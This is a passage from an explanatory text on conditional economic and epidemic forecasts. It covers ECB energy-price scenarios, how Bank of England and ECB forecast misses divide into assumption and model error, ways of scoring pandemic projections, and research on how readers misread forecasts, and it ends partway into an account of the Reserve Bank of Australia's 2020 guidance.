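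Calibration is also a modest standard. A forecaster who gives inflation a 50% chance of exceeding the target every quarter will be perfectly calibrated if it does so half the time, but the forecasts will be useless because they don't distinguish one quarter from another. A good forecast also needs resolution, meaning that it assigns higher probabilities when the event goes on to happen than when it doesn't. *Calibration and Resolution Diagnostics for Bank of England Density Forecasts*, an earlier study, tested the Bank's fan charts for both qualities and added to previous evidence of their limitations.

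### Energy prices in the euro area

The European Central Bank's *Eurosystem staff macroeconomic projections for the euro area, June 2026* (2026) shows how an assumption about energy prices affects the forecast. In the baseline, energy prices follow futures prices and inflation is 2.3% in 2027. The report also shows what happens if energy prices follow other paths. Staff took most of these paths from the prices of options, which are contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. By comparing options with different fixed prices, they could work out how much weight traders seemed to give each possible future price of oil and gas.

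| Path of energy prices | Energy prices in 2027, compared with baseline | Effect on 2027 inflation | Resulting inflation | Effect on 2027 growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile | −40% | −1.2 points | 1.1% | +0.5 points |
| 25th percentile | −17% | −0.5 | 1.8% | +0.2 |
| 75th percentile | +22% | +0.6 | 2.9% | −0.3 |
| 95th percentile | +79% | +2.1 | 4.4% | −0.8 |
| Constant at May 21 level | +34% | +1.0 | 3.3% | −0.4 |

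Each 10% rise in energy prices adds roughly 0.3 percentage points to inflation throughout the table, as in the invented example. The range is lopsided because energy prices can rise by more than 100% but can't fall by more than that.

Inflation varies by 3.3 points from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Those percentiles are about 3.3 standard deviations apart on a bell curve, so energy prices alone gave 2027 inflation a standard deviation of roughly 1 point. If all other causes together contributed a standard deviation of 0.8 points, a range that took the futures path as given would be almost 40% too narrow.

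The last row assumes that oil prices stay constant, whereas traders expected them to fall sharply. The baseline has oil averaging $112 a barrel in the second quarter of 2026 and $82 in 2027. If the price stayed where it was on May 21, it would be 35% above the baseline in 2027. Following futures prices and holding prices constant give inflation forecasts a full percentage point apart, though both conventions look neutral. The Bank of England combined them between August 2019 and November 2022, when its forecasts followed futures prices for six months and then held energy prices flat.

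The ECB describes the percentiles as "risk-neutral", which means that they include what people will pay for protection. The chance of prices above the 95th percentile is therefore not necessarily one in twenty. Suppose a contract pays $100 if oil rises above a certain price, and the true chance of this is 5%. An airline might pay $7 for the contract, because the money would arrive when the airline most needed it. Anyone who reads the price as a probability will then put the chance at 7%. Option prices therefore probably exaggerate the risk of very expensive oil during a war, though oil producers who want protection against low prices may distort the low percentiles too.

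The percentiles also apply to each date separately, so a path on which oil and gas both stay at their 95th percentiles until the end of 2028 is less likely than a single quarter at that level. ECB staff used this path for their severe scenario. They state that they assign no probabilities to their scenarios, but a reader who sees "95th percentile" is likely to think of a one-in-twenty chance. Lane (2026), in *Outlook for the euro area economy*, shows that staff kept the method for the next round, using option prices from August 19.

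### Scenarios in which policy does not respond

Severe scenarios can mislead in the opposite direction. By convention, ECB staff keep monetary and fiscal policy the same as in the baseline, however bad the scenario becomes. In the severe scenario, inflation reaches 5.3% in 2027 but short-term interest rates average only 2.8%. Subtracting inflation gives a real interest rate of −2.5%, compared with +0.5% in the baseline, so borrowing is three percentage points cheaper in real terms despite the high inflation.

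No central bank with a 2% target would plan to let this happen. The ECB acknowledges that higher interest rates or government help with energy bills would probably offset part of the rise in inflation. Bernanke argues more generally that scenarios without a policy response "overstate the costs".

However, the convention can understate the damage to growth. Low real interest rates encourage spending, so the economy in the severe scenario grows by 1.6% in 2028, slightly faster than in the baseline. ECB staff note that output would be lower if the central bank raised rates in response to persistent inflation. The combination of 5.3% inflation and 1.6% growth the year after is therefore implausible. A central bank could avoid some of the inflation only by accepting weaker growth.

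The convention shows policymakers how large a problem they would face if they did nothing, but it is less suitable for measuring risk. In the energy example, suppose the central bank's response would offset a third of the effect of energy prices, reducing it from 0.6 to 0.4 points. The true standard deviation of inflation is then √(0.8² + 0.4²), or about 0.9. Holding energy prices fixed understates it at 0.8, and letting them vary while the central bank does nothing overstates it at 1.0. The overstatement is mainly a problem at longer horizons, because interest rates take time to affect inflation and a central bank can therefore offset little of an energy shock in the first year.

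### When several assumptions fail together

A table that changes one assumption at a time shows which ones matter most, but not how bad things could get. If inflation depends on two uncertain assumptions, x₁ and x₂, with sensitivities b₁ and b₂, their combined contribution to its variance is:

b₁²Var(x₁) + b₂²Var(x₂) + 2b₁b₂Cov(x₁, x₂)

The last term measures whether the two variables tend to push inflation in the same direction at the same time. A test that changes only one variable at a time cannot detect this, because the other is held fixed.

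In a simple example, assumptions about energy prices, the exchange rate and wage claims each contribute a standard deviation of 0.5 points to inflation. A war could easily raise energy prices, weaken the currency and lead workers to ask for higher wages. The table shows the chance that the three together add more than 1.5 points to inflation.

| What varies | Standard deviation of the combined effect | Chance of adding more than 1.5 points |
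|---|---|---|
| One assumption, with the others fixed | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| All three, independently | 0.9 | 4% |
| All three, with correlations of 0.6 | 1.3 | 12% |

Three separate sensitivity tests would each make a 1.5-point overshoot look almost impossible, when the true chance is about one in eight.

The formula assumes that effects add up, but large shocks may strengthen one another. The ECB's severe scenario allows for this. Like the sensitivity table, it uses the 95th percentile of energy prices, but it adds financial stress, weaker world trade and stronger reactions from wages and other prices. In this scenario, inflation in 2027 is 3.0 points above the baseline, compared with 2.1 points from energy prices alone. At the 75th percentile, the figures are 0.7 and 0.6, so the extra effects are small for a moderate shock and large for a severe one.

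These gaps are only a rough guide, because staff used one model for the scenarios and an average of several for the sensitivity table. Staff also deliberately built the stronger reactions into the scenarios, after their standard models had underestimated how far energy costs spread to other prices in 2021–24. The gaps therefore reflect their judgement about that episode as much as independent evidence.

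Even the severe scenario leaves out physical shortages of energy, which ECB staff estimate would add another 0.4 points to inflation in 2027 and take 0.3 points off growth. It also leaves out a severe shortage of jet fuel, which they estimate would add 0.2 points to inflation and take 0.1 points off growth. If both happened and their effects simply added up, inflation would be 5.9% and the economy would not grow.

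Errors in different assumptions can also offset each other. If two errors each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points and a correlation of −0.6, their combined standard deviation is 0.45 points, less than either has alone. Errors about interest rates often offset other errors in this way. Adding up the worst result from every sensitivity test would then exaggerate the risk.

The Bank of England's fan charts had a similar gap, since the committee drew a separate one for each variable. Suppose one fan gives a 10% chance of very high inflation and another a 10% chance of very high unemployment. The chance of both is 1% if they are independent, 10% if they always occur together and zero if they never do. Bernanke points out that a change in one fan should have affected the others, but he considered it impractical to run the hundreds of simulations, with different combinations of shocks, needed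 to make the fans consistent.

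## Separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

A forecast range shows how wrong the forecaster expects to be. Once the actual figures are published, economists can also ask why the forecast missed. If the error came from the oil price assumption, a central bank might look for a better assumption or publish more scenarios. If the forecast would have missed even with the right oil price, the bank has misunderstood the economy. Bernanke recommended that Bank of England staff explain their significant forecast errors, particularly those not caused by surprises in the usual conditioning assumptions.

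### How to divide a miss

The usual method has four steps:

1. Take the old forecast, with the model, data and judgements behind it.
2. Replace each assumed path with what happened.
3. Run the same model again and change nothing else.
4. Call the change in the forecast assumption error, and call the rest of the miss model error.

Write f(x*) for the published forecast, f(x) for the forecast that the same model gives with the actual value of x, and y for the outturn. Then:

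y − f(x*) = [f(x) − f(x*)] + [y − f(x)]

The first bracket is assumption error and the second is model error. In the energy example, the baseline held energy prices flat and gave inflation of 2.0%. Suppose energy prices rise by 40% and inflation turns out to be 4.0%. The forecaster puts the 40% rise into the same model, in which each 10% adds 0.3 points to inflation, and gets 3.2%. So 1.2 points of the 2.0-point miss are assumption error and the other 0.8 are model error.

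"Model error" is a broad label, since the 0.8 points might come from a sensitivity that was too low, a poor staff adjustment to the model's results, or an unforeseeable port strike. The two kinds of error can also have opposite signs. Had inflation come out at 2.5%, the assumption error would still have been 1.2 points and the model error −0.7. The forecast would have missed by only 0.5 points because two larger errors partly cancelled out.

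The split also depends on the model used. Suppose, as before, that the 40% rise sets off wage claims and actually adds 2.0 points to inflation. A forecaster whose model includes those claims would attribute the whole miss to the energy assumption, while one whose model omits them would attribute only 1.2 points to it. Both calculations are correct. There would have been no miss if energy prices had stayed flat, or if the forecaster had used the better model and the right energy prices.

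### The Bank of England's forecast of August 2021

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that inflation would peak at 4.0% at the end of that year and return gradually to the 2% target by the end of 2023. Inflation averaged 10.8% in the fourth quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast, and did not get close to the forecast path again until mid-2024.

Bank staff's worst assumption was that the price of gas would stay flat beyond the first six months. The price path they used was 77% too low for the third quarter of 2022, meaning gas cost more than four times what they had assumed.

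In its January 2026 evaluation, the Bank of England estimates that energy prices account for about 4 points of the miss. Other countries' export prices also rose faster than staff expected, as supply chains struggled after the pandemic. If companies had passed on these increases to British shops at the usual rate, they would explain nearly 1 point. Staff think the increases may have added a further 2 points because companies passed on their costs faster and more fully than usual.

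*Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that Bank staff published alongside the evaluation, divides the same forecast error differently. It puts the actual paths of energy prices, interest rates, sterling, government spending and five measures of the world economy into COMPASS, the Bank's main economic model.

| Source of the 8.2-point miss | Bank of England's evaluation | Abiry and colleagues |
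|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | About 4 | 3.9 |
| World prices, at the model's normal pass-through | Nearly 1 | 1.9 |
| Unusually strong pass-through of world prices | Perhaps 2 | No separate estimate |
| Weaker pound | No separate estimate | 0.4 |
| Other assumptions, including interest rates | No separate estimate | About −0.5 |
| Remainder | About 1 | 2.5 |

Abiry and colleagues attribute 5.7 points to all the assumptions together, but the three they list add up to 6.2. The −0.5 is the difference, and higher interest rates probably explain much of it. In August 2021 traders expected the policy rate to rise by 0.45 points, but the Bank raised it by 5.15, which held inflation down.

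The two studies agree on little except energy. Errors in the energy assumptions account for about half of the miss, and counting all the assumptions in COMPASS raises the share to 70%. If the unusual pass-through of world prices is also counted, external events explain about 85%. But the 2 extra points from pass-through belong under model error, because they reflect how British companies set prices, which the Bank's models of 2021 got wrong.

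World export prices are a doubtful case too. The British forecast takes them as given, so they are formally an assumption, but Bank staff forecast them. If staff misjudge the world economy, the mistake appears as a wrong input to the British forecast, but it is still a forecasting error by the Bank.

The estimate for energy also departs from the third step of the method. Staff used a version of COMPASS that entered the Bank's forecasting process only in February 2025, with a treatment of energy that they had improved after the events in question. The result is what the Bank would have forecast if it had known both future gas prices and what it later learned about the effects of expensive gas. Some of the model's 2021 error may therefore be counted as assumption error.

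### Why inflation stayed high

Wrong assumptions explain little of the Bank's forecast errors since August 2021. Inflation has on average been nearly 2 percentage points higher than the Bank forecast two years earlier, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Energy prices fell faster than the Bank assumed in the forecasts it made between November 2021 and August 2022, so correcting those forecasts for energy lowers them and makes the errors larger.

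The Bank's main explanation is that high inflation led workers to ask for higher pay, and companies then raised prices again to cover it. By one model's estimate, this added nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. The Bank also thinks workers may have become less willing to accept a fall in real pay, or companies may have changed how they set prices.

If so, the energy shock contributes to forecast errors in two ways. In the August 2021 forecast, it appears mostly as assumption error. In later forecasts, which started from the higher energy prices, its delayed effects on wages appear as model error. Splitting each forecast's error into assumption and model components separately hides this connection.

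For growth, by contrast, wrong assumptions about energy, interest rates and government borrowing explain most of the Bank's medium-term errors. GDP growth was about half a point a year stronger than the Bank forecast after mid-2021. The gloomy forecasts of August and November 2022 assumed much higher gas prices than Britain ended up paying. Since the same method attributes most of the inflation errors in those years to the Bank's model, there is some evidence that it does not simply excuse the Bank's models, though the Bank had only five forecasts from this period that it could check three years later.

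### The European Central Bank's errors

Staff at the ECB have used the same method for longer and on more forecasts. In *What explains recent errors in the inflation projections*, Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues (2022) attributed about three-quarters of the errors in 2021 and early 2022 to wrong assumptions, mostly about energy. They thought much of the error in inflation excluding energy and food came from lasting supply bottlenecks, a faster recovery than expected and perhaps an unusually strong effect of energy prices.

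*The empirical performance of ECB/Eurosystem staff inflation projections since 2000* (Chahad, Hofmann-Drahonsky and colleagues, 2024), a later study, also covers calmer years. It corrects forecasts of inflation between 2012 and early 2024, using the sensitivities that staff had estimated at the time. The table shows how much each correction would have reduced the typical error (root mean squared error).

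| | Current quarter | Four quarters ahead | Eight quarters ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error before correction | 0.14 points | 2.40 points | 2.66 points |
| Reduction from correcting oil prices | 11% | 16% | 17% |
| Reduction from correcting all market prices | 12% | 20% | 19% |
| Reduction from correcting all assumptions | 14% | 29% | 40% |

With every assumption corrected, the typical error is about 1.7 points a year ahead and 1.6 points two years ahead. It no longer grows with the horizon, so failed assumptions seem to be the main reason the second year was harder to forecast than the first.

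More than half of the 40% comes from assumptions that can't be looked up in a market, such as foreign demand and trading partners' export prices, so economists have to forecast them, as in Britain. The study leaves out gas prices, which were important after the pandemic, so the true share of assumption error is probably larger.

These reductions look small next to the three-quarters figure for 2021 and early 2022, partly because they are measured differently. A 40% cut in the root mean squared error is a 64% cut in the average squared error, since 0.6² is 0.36. The earlier figure also comes from a period when one assumption was badly wrong, while the later study averages over twelve years.

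A wrong assumption can also account for a large share of a small error. The ECB found that energy prices accounted for about 60% of its short-term inflation errors in 2025 and 70% in the first quarter of 2026, although energy makes up less than a tenth of what households buy. Its forecasts for the next quarter were typically wrong by only about 0.3 percentage points in 2025, so energy contributed roughly 0.2 points. By comparison, half of the Bank of England's error in 2022 was about 4 points, twenty times as much.

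### Could anyone have done better?

Correcting a forecast with hindsight shows only how much the forecaster would have gained from knowing the future. The best way to judge how much they could have gained by choosing better assumptions is to compare their forecast with those of outside forecasters, who were free to use any view of energy prices or interest rates.

Outside forecasters did about as well as the central banks. From 2015 to 2025, their typical error in forecasting British inflation was about 10% larger than the Bank of England's a year ahead and equal to the Bank's two and three years ahead. In the euro area, the survey firm Consensus Economics and the Eurosystem were almost equally accurate a year or more ahead. Consensus's forecasts were somewhat better for the current and next quarter, but its respondents had slightly newer data. Chahad and colleagues found no statistically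 significant difference between the two at any horizon.

The ECB's forecast errors two years ahead would have been 40% smaller if it had known the actual values of the variables it made assumptions about. But professional forecasters who didn't use the ECB's conventions were no more accurate than the ECB. This is good evidence that conditioning doesn't make central bank forecasts much less accurate, and it agrees with the finding that the choice of interest-rate assumption barely affects accuracy.

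The comparison is limited, though, because outside forecasters read the central banks' forecasts and look at the same futures prices, so they may share the same mistakes. If everyone relies on futures prices, equal accuracy is not evidence that no better assumption was available.

### When the correction misleads

The accuracy of the rerun depends on the accuracy of the model. The ECB's standard models understated the effect of energy costs on other prices in 2021–24, so a rerun using them would attribute too little of that period's forecast errors to energy and leave the rest unexplained. A model that exaggerated the effect of energy would attribute too much to it, and a poor forecast could then be wrongly put down to bad luck.

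Assumptions are also linked. In the energy example, suppose the central bank responds to the 40% rise in energy prices by raising its policy rate, which lowers inflation by 0.4 points. The original forecast assumed an unchanged rate. Actual inflation is still 4.0%, but the split between assumption error and model error now depends on which assumptions the forecaster corrects.

| Assumptions corrected | Rerun forecast | Assumption error | Model error |
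|---|---|---|---|
| Energy prices only | 3.2% | 1.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Policy rate only | 1.6% | −0.4 | 2.4 |
| Both | 2.8% | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The method as written corrects both the energy price and interest rate assumptions, but it still treats the rate rise as a separate surprise. Anyone who had known about the energy prices would have expected the central bank to react. Abiry and colleagues acknowledge that interest rates and government spending respond to whatever else hits the economy, and that a rerun that fixes their paths removes that response.

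Institutions can use this method to excuse their forecast errors, because they usually decide what counts as an assumption and run the correction themselves. A wrong assumption excuses a forecaster only if nobody could reasonably have chosen a better one at the time. The Bank of England has a good defence under that test for its August 2021 forecast, made six months before Russia invaded Ukraine.

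The Bank has a weaker defence for August 2022. Its main forecast again held energy prices flat, which kept gas near its record price. Futures prices were lower, and the Bank's rate-setting committee considered a scenario that followed them. The Bank switched to futures prices in November, and gas prices then fell even faster than futures had implied. The resulting miss counts as assumption error in the arithmetic, but the Bank had chosen the convention and had a better one available.

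A long run of errors in the same direction is another warning sign. Chahad and colleagues found that the ECB's forecasts of energy inflation were biased beyond five quarters ahead. They attribute this to a bias in long-horizon oil futures that arises partly from storage costs. Forecasters can estimate and correct for such a bias, as they can for the bias from assuming British fuel duty rises that governments keep cancelling.

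### Testing many forecasts at once

Outsiders usually can't rerun a central bank's model, and a single forecast error may be bad luck. Economists therefore also test long series of forecasts. In the standard test, they check whether information the forecaster had at the time predicts the errors. If it does, they call the forecasts inefficient, because the forecaster didn't make full use of that information.

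Conditional forecasts can fail this test even when the forecaster has used all the information well. Suppose Federal Reserve staff assume the policy rate will stay at 1%, although they expect it to rise to 3%. Their inflation forecast will usually be too high, because the rate increases will hold inflation down. If rate increases tend to follow strong growth, strong growth will predict the errors. Staff will then appear to have ignored growth, even though they only followed their convention of assuming a constant rate.

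Faust and Wright (2006), in *Efficient forecast tests for conditional policy forecasts*, add the gap between the assumed and expected interest rates to the test:

error = γz + β₀g₀ + β₁g₁ + … + β_h g_h + noise

Here z is something the forecaster knew, such as recent growth. Each g is the gap between the assumed and expected policy rate in one quarter up to the forecast horizon h, and the β terms measure how much these gaps move the forecast. Together they account for the errors that come from the convention. If γ still differs from zero, the forecaster has wasted information.

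Outsiders don't know what interest rate the central bank expected, so Faust and Wright try two ways around this. The first assumes that the bank expected the same rate as traders, whose expectations can be inferred from futures prices. The second uses the gap between the rate assumed in the forecast and the rate the bank later set, but only the part that could have been predicted from information available at the time. This avoids the assumption about traders, but it tests the forecast and the bank's unpublished view of interest rates together, so a failure doesn't show which was wrong.

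They applied both versions to the Federal Reserve's staff forecast, then called the Greenbook, and to the Bank of England's forecasts. When they assumed that the banks agreed with traders, they found evidence of inefficiency in both. Some of it was stronger than in the standard test, so ignoring the convention can hide real forecasting mistakes as well as suggest false ones. Without that assumption, the evidence was weaker and was clearest for the Greenbook's forecasts of growth in the current and next quarter. The practical effect may have been small.

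Faust and Wright's method needs no access to the bank's own model, but it works only if the gaps are modest, their effects are linear, and the policy rate is the only variable that staff deliberately fix at a value they don't expect. Faust and Wright thought the last condition held for the Greenbook. It would be harder to defend for the Bank of England, which also has to accept the government's announced tax and spending plans.

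In the published version, Faust and Wright (2008) conclude that conditioning is a "substantial impediment" to judging central bank forecasts, and that inefficiency may go unnoticed for longer than it would if the banks published unconditional forecasts. This is a reason to publish an unconditional best guess even if it would be no more accurate, since outsiders would find out sooner if it was bad. Seven years later, Clark and McCracken (2015), in *Evaluating Conditional Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions*, noted that there was still little work on how to evaluate conditional forecasts, despite their wide use.

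### Forecasts that change behaviour

Economists forecasting British inflation can treat the price of gas as an outside event, because their forecast does not affect it. Interest rates are different, because a central bank that forecasts high inflation will raise its rate to prevent it. Epidemics are harder still, because governments and millions of people may react to a forecast, and their reactions determine how far the disease spreads. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* (2023), a preprint on American COVID-19 projections, lists uncertainty about human action among the reasons why nobody can forecast an epidemic more than a few weeks ahead.

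The best-known example is a projection that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published in September 2014, during the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. Reported cases were doubling every 15 to 20 days in Liberia and every 30 to 40 days in Sierra Leone. The CDC calculated that, if nothing changed, the two countries would have about 550,000 reported cases by January 20, 2015. It estimated that there were 2.5 times as many actual cases as reported ones, or 1.4 million cases in total.

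By that date the two countries had reported about 19,000 cases. The fair comparison is with the 550,000, since both figures exclude unreported cases. Even by that comparison, the projection was almost thirty times too high.

The CDC had also published a scenario in which about 70% of patients were in treatment units or other places where they were unlikely to infect anyone, and the dead were buried safely. In that scenario the epidemic declined and eventually ended. Defenders of the projection can say that the warning worked, since the world sent help, people changed their behaviour, and the 1.4 million cases never happened.

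The timing weakens that defence. President Obama had announced a large military mission to Liberia a week before the CDC published its figures. New cases in Liberia were already near their peak, as people changed how they cared for the sick and buried the dead. Officials may have seen the projections early, and the published figure may have helped sustain funding, but it can't have caused a slowdown that had already begun.

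A short-term projection from the same CDC study is a partial test of the model. Using data up to late August, the CDC projected about 8,000 reported cases in the two countries by September 30. The actual count was about 6,300, so the projection was roughly a quarter too high after a month. If that error had kept compounding at the same rate, the projection would have been about three times too high by late January. Changes in behaviour and outside help would then account for most of the thirtyfold gap. This calculation is rough, because some people had already changed their behaviour in September and overwhelmed clinics may have reported cases late.

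### Scoring pandemic scenarios

During the COVID-19 pandemic, American researchers tried to make longer projections easier to check. *The US COVID-19 and Influenza Scenario Modeling Hubs*, by Loo, Howerton and colleagues, describes their project, which made projections several months ahead between December 2020 and April 2023. In a typical round, the organisers chose two uncertain factors, such as vaccine uptake and the spread of a new variant, and gave each a high and a low setting. Several modelling teams then made projections for all four combinations.

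To score such projections, evaluators have to decide which scenario came closest to reality. They should compare each scenario's assumptions with events, for example assumed vaccine uptake with actual uptake. Choosing the scenario whose projected deaths came closest would be circular, because one of four widely spaced projections is likely to be nearly right by luck.

*Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub*, which covers nearly 1.8 million national and state projections, found that scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, after which unanticipated variants invalidated key assumptions. While the assumptions held, the projected ranges contained close to the target proportion of outcomes.

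Coverage alone is too easy to achieve, because a modeller can always widen the ranges. Epidemiologists therefore also use the weighted interval score, which combines scores for several ranges. Each of these scores is the width of the range plus a penalty if the outturn falls outside it. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance by which the outturn falls outside. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* used the weighted interval score for short-term forecasts.

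Suppose that one team gives an 80% range of 1,000 to 2,000 deaths and another gives 500 to 3,000. A lower score is better.

| Outturn | Score for 1,000–2,000 | Score for 500–3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 deaths | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| 2,300 deaths | 1,000 + 10 × 300 = 4,000 | 2,500 |

A narrow range scores better than a wide one if it contains the outcome, and much worse if it doesn't. In the study of short-term forecasts, a combination of the teams' forecasts scored 39% better than a simple baseline model.

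The Scenario Modeling Hub also combined its teams' projections in a way that preserved their disagreements. Suppose one model projects 900 to 1,100 deaths and another 1,900 to 2,100. Averaging the ends of the ranges gives 1,400 to 1,600, a range to which neither model assigns much probability. The hub instead averaged the probabilities, a method known as a linear opinion pool. In this example, the combined projection runs from about 900 to 2,100, with most of the probability near the two ends. When the scenarios' assumptions held, this combination was consistently more reliable than any single model.

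The good coverage comes from weeks when the assumptions held, so it is evidence about the models. A hospital planning six months ahead also needed to know that the assumptions would probably fail before then, and a range that assumes no new variant can't include that risk. A fair evaluation would report coverage both for all weeks and for the weeks when the assumptions held, since the difference shows how much coverage users lost by treating a scenario as a forecast.

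### What evaluators can still score

If people respond to a warning, accuracy may be the wrong aim. Suppose that an epidemic would cause 100,000 cases if nobody expected it, and that people take precautions that prevent 800 cases for every 1,000 in the official forecast. A forecast of 100,000 then results in 20,000 cases, and critics call it alarmist. The only forecast that comes true is about 56,000, because it prevents about 44,000 cases, but about 36,000 more people fall ill than if the health agency had forecast 100,000.

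This does not justify exaggeration. In the example, 100,000 is an honest forecast of what will happen if nobody acts, and the agency needs to state that condition. People would also stop responding if an agency kept publishing frightening figures that never came true, so its next warning would prevent fewer cases.

Once people have acted on a warning, evaluators cannot test a forecast that assumed inaction by comparing it with the final total. The total may fall below the forecast because the warning worked or because the model was bad, so it cannot show on its own whether the agency or its critics are right. Evaluators can still check the forecast against the first few weeks, before a response could have had much effect. They can also compare districts that responded early with those that responded late, or put the measured changes in behaviour into the original model and see whether it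 reproduces the actual total.

Even that rerun takes people's actual behaviour as given, though the model should have predicted some of it. People stay at home when their neighbours die, whether or not they have seen a forecast. For Ebola in 2014, a rerun could test whether the CDC was right about how much safe burials and isolation slow the disease, but it could not show how many people would have changed their behaviour without the warning.

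## How readers take conditional forecasts

Whether a warning changes behaviour depends on who reads it and whether they notice the condition attached. The public hears about official forecasts mostly through the press, traders use them to price bonds, and officials use them in their own forecasts. Psychologists have tested general habits of judgement on thousands of people, and economists have measured how market prices react to central bank forecasts. But very few studies have directly tested how people read a forecast when its condition is left out. Such a test would give one group a forecast with its condition and another group the same forecast without it, then ask both what they expect to happen.

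### Imagining, explaining and anchoring

People tend to think an event is more likely once they have imagined it. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 undergraduates to imagine a result of the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Jimmy Carter winning rated his chances higher than did those who imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would reach a major post-season game, but they did not predict a better record.

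Ross, Lepper and colleagues (1977) gave people a psychiatric patient's case history and asked them to explain a later event in the patient's life. Explaining the event made it seem more likely, even to people who knew from the start that it was invented.

Imagining can also change what people do. Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter (1982) asked some householders to imagine using cable television and gave others only a description of its benefits. About 47% of the first group later subscribed, compared with 20% of the second. But the effect can reverse. When Sherman, Cialdini, Schwartzman and Reynolds asked students to imagine catching a disease whose symptoms were hard to picture, the students thought they were less likely to catch it.

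Koehler reviewed this work in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991). He argued that people who explain or imagine something temporarily assume that it is true and then check how well it fits what they know, so any task that makes them do this should raise their confidence in it. Tešić and Hahn report that later research has consistently found that explanations have this effect, and that simple explanations are easier to believe.

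Readers of a baseline scenario have to suppose, for example, that energy prices stay flat, and follow the consequences through several chapters. On Koehler's account, this should lead them to overestimate the probability of flat prices, which is a milder mistake than forgetting that the forecast assumes them.

The energy example gives an idea of how much milder the imagination effect is than dropping the condition. The forecaster put the chance of flat prices at 50% and had a best guess for inflation of 2.3%. Suppose reading the baseline raises a reader's estimate of that chance to 65%, and the other two possibilities shrink in proportion. The reader's best guess falls to 2.21%. A reader who drops the condition will expect the baseline figure of 2.0%. Even under this generous assumption, the imagination effect accounts for less than a third of the gap between the best guess and the baseline.

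Considering an alternative weakens the effect. Hirt and Markman found in 1995 that people who also explained a different plausible outcome became less confident in the first one. This suggests that a report with several scenarios would cause less distortion, if people read more than one.

Detail makes a story more convincing too, although each added detail can only make it less probable. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known demonstration in 1983. They described Linda, a bright and outspoken woman who had cared about social justice as a student, and asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, but 85% chose it.

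They also tested 115 professional forecasters at a conference in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then break off. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the break in relations and 0.47% for the invasion and the break together.

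Readers may overrate the probability of an adverse scenario as well as that of the baseline, because a scenario in which a closed strait raises oil prices, workers demand higher pay and banks stop lending is a better story than "growth will be weak". They probably overrate the baseline more often, because institutions usually describe it in the most detail.

The third mechanism is anchoring, in which people start from a number they have seen and adjust too little. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked them what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The gap between the answers was more than a third of the gap between the spins, even though people had watched the number come up at random.

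Anchoring has held up best in later tests. In 2014 the Many Labs project repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. All four effects exceeded one standard deviation and were larger than in the original study. Anchors have a less reliable effect on prices. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) repeated an experiment on how much people wanted to be paid for listening to an unpleasant noise and found only a weak effect, which could have been due to chance.

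How often people make the conjunction mistake depends on how the experimenter asks the question. When Fiedler asked in 1988 how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description, the share of people making the mistake fell from 91% to 22%. Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) still found it in some versions of the frequency question. The imagination studies are mostly small and old, and researchers have retested them less.

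None of these experiments used an official forecast. An official inflation forecast, unlike a wheel of fortune, contains information, so someone who stays close to it may be behaving sensibly.

### Experiments with forecasts

To study what households learn from central banks, Coibion, Georgarakos and colleagues (2023), in *Forward Guidance and Household Expectations*, gave more than 25,000 Americans one of 22 pieces of information about inflation or interest rates. Information about interest rates this year and next strongly affected people's expectations. Adding rates for later years made no further difference.

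Press coverage shortens the message and also weakens its effect. In an earlier experiment with nearly 20,000 people, Coibion, Gorodnichenko and Weber (2022) found that reading a news story about a Federal Reserve meeting changed inflation expectations about half as much as reading the Fed's own statement. These experiments are good evidence on whether people absorb a figure, but they did not test whether people absorb the condition it depends on.

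More experimenters have tested how readers respond to a range. Rholes and Petersen (2021), in *Should Central Banks Communicate Uncertainty in Their Projections?*, had people forecast inflation in a simulated economy. Some saw the central bank's single figure and others saw a distribution. The single figure drew people's expectations together and made them more certain, while the distribution left them further apart and less certain. Adding the distribution to the single figure removed much of that figure's influence. A central bank that wants to steer expectations may see the weaker influence as a drawback, but it is an improvement for readers judging risk.

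Adding a numerical range to a figure seems to reduce trust in it only slightly. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) found this in five experiments with 5,780 people, using figures such as unemployment and migration. Those figures were estimates of present facts, but Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) tested forecasts by asking people to decide whether to salt roads before a possible frost. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecast more than those who saw only a temperature.

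Readers can also misread a forecast chart. The US National Hurricane Center draws a widening cone around the expected track of a storm, sized so that the storm's centre stays inside it about two times in three. Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues (2007) found that many people in Florida who used the cone in 2004 had looked at the line in the middle and felt safe if they lived some way from it. In a laboratory study, Ruginski and colleagues (2016) found that people who saw the cone tended to think the storm itself would grow.

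Even readers who interpret a forecast range correctly still need to know what the forecast assumes. If a fan chart assumes that interest rates will follow the market path, readers can learn from it how uncertain inflation is without learning that the central bank disagrees with the market.

### A date that Australians took as a promise

In March 2020 the Reserve Bank of Australia (RBA) cut its policy rate to 0.25%. It said it would not raise the rate until there was progress towards full employment and it was confident that inflation would stay within its target range of 2 to 3%. It also began buying government bonds to hold down the yield on three-year bonds.

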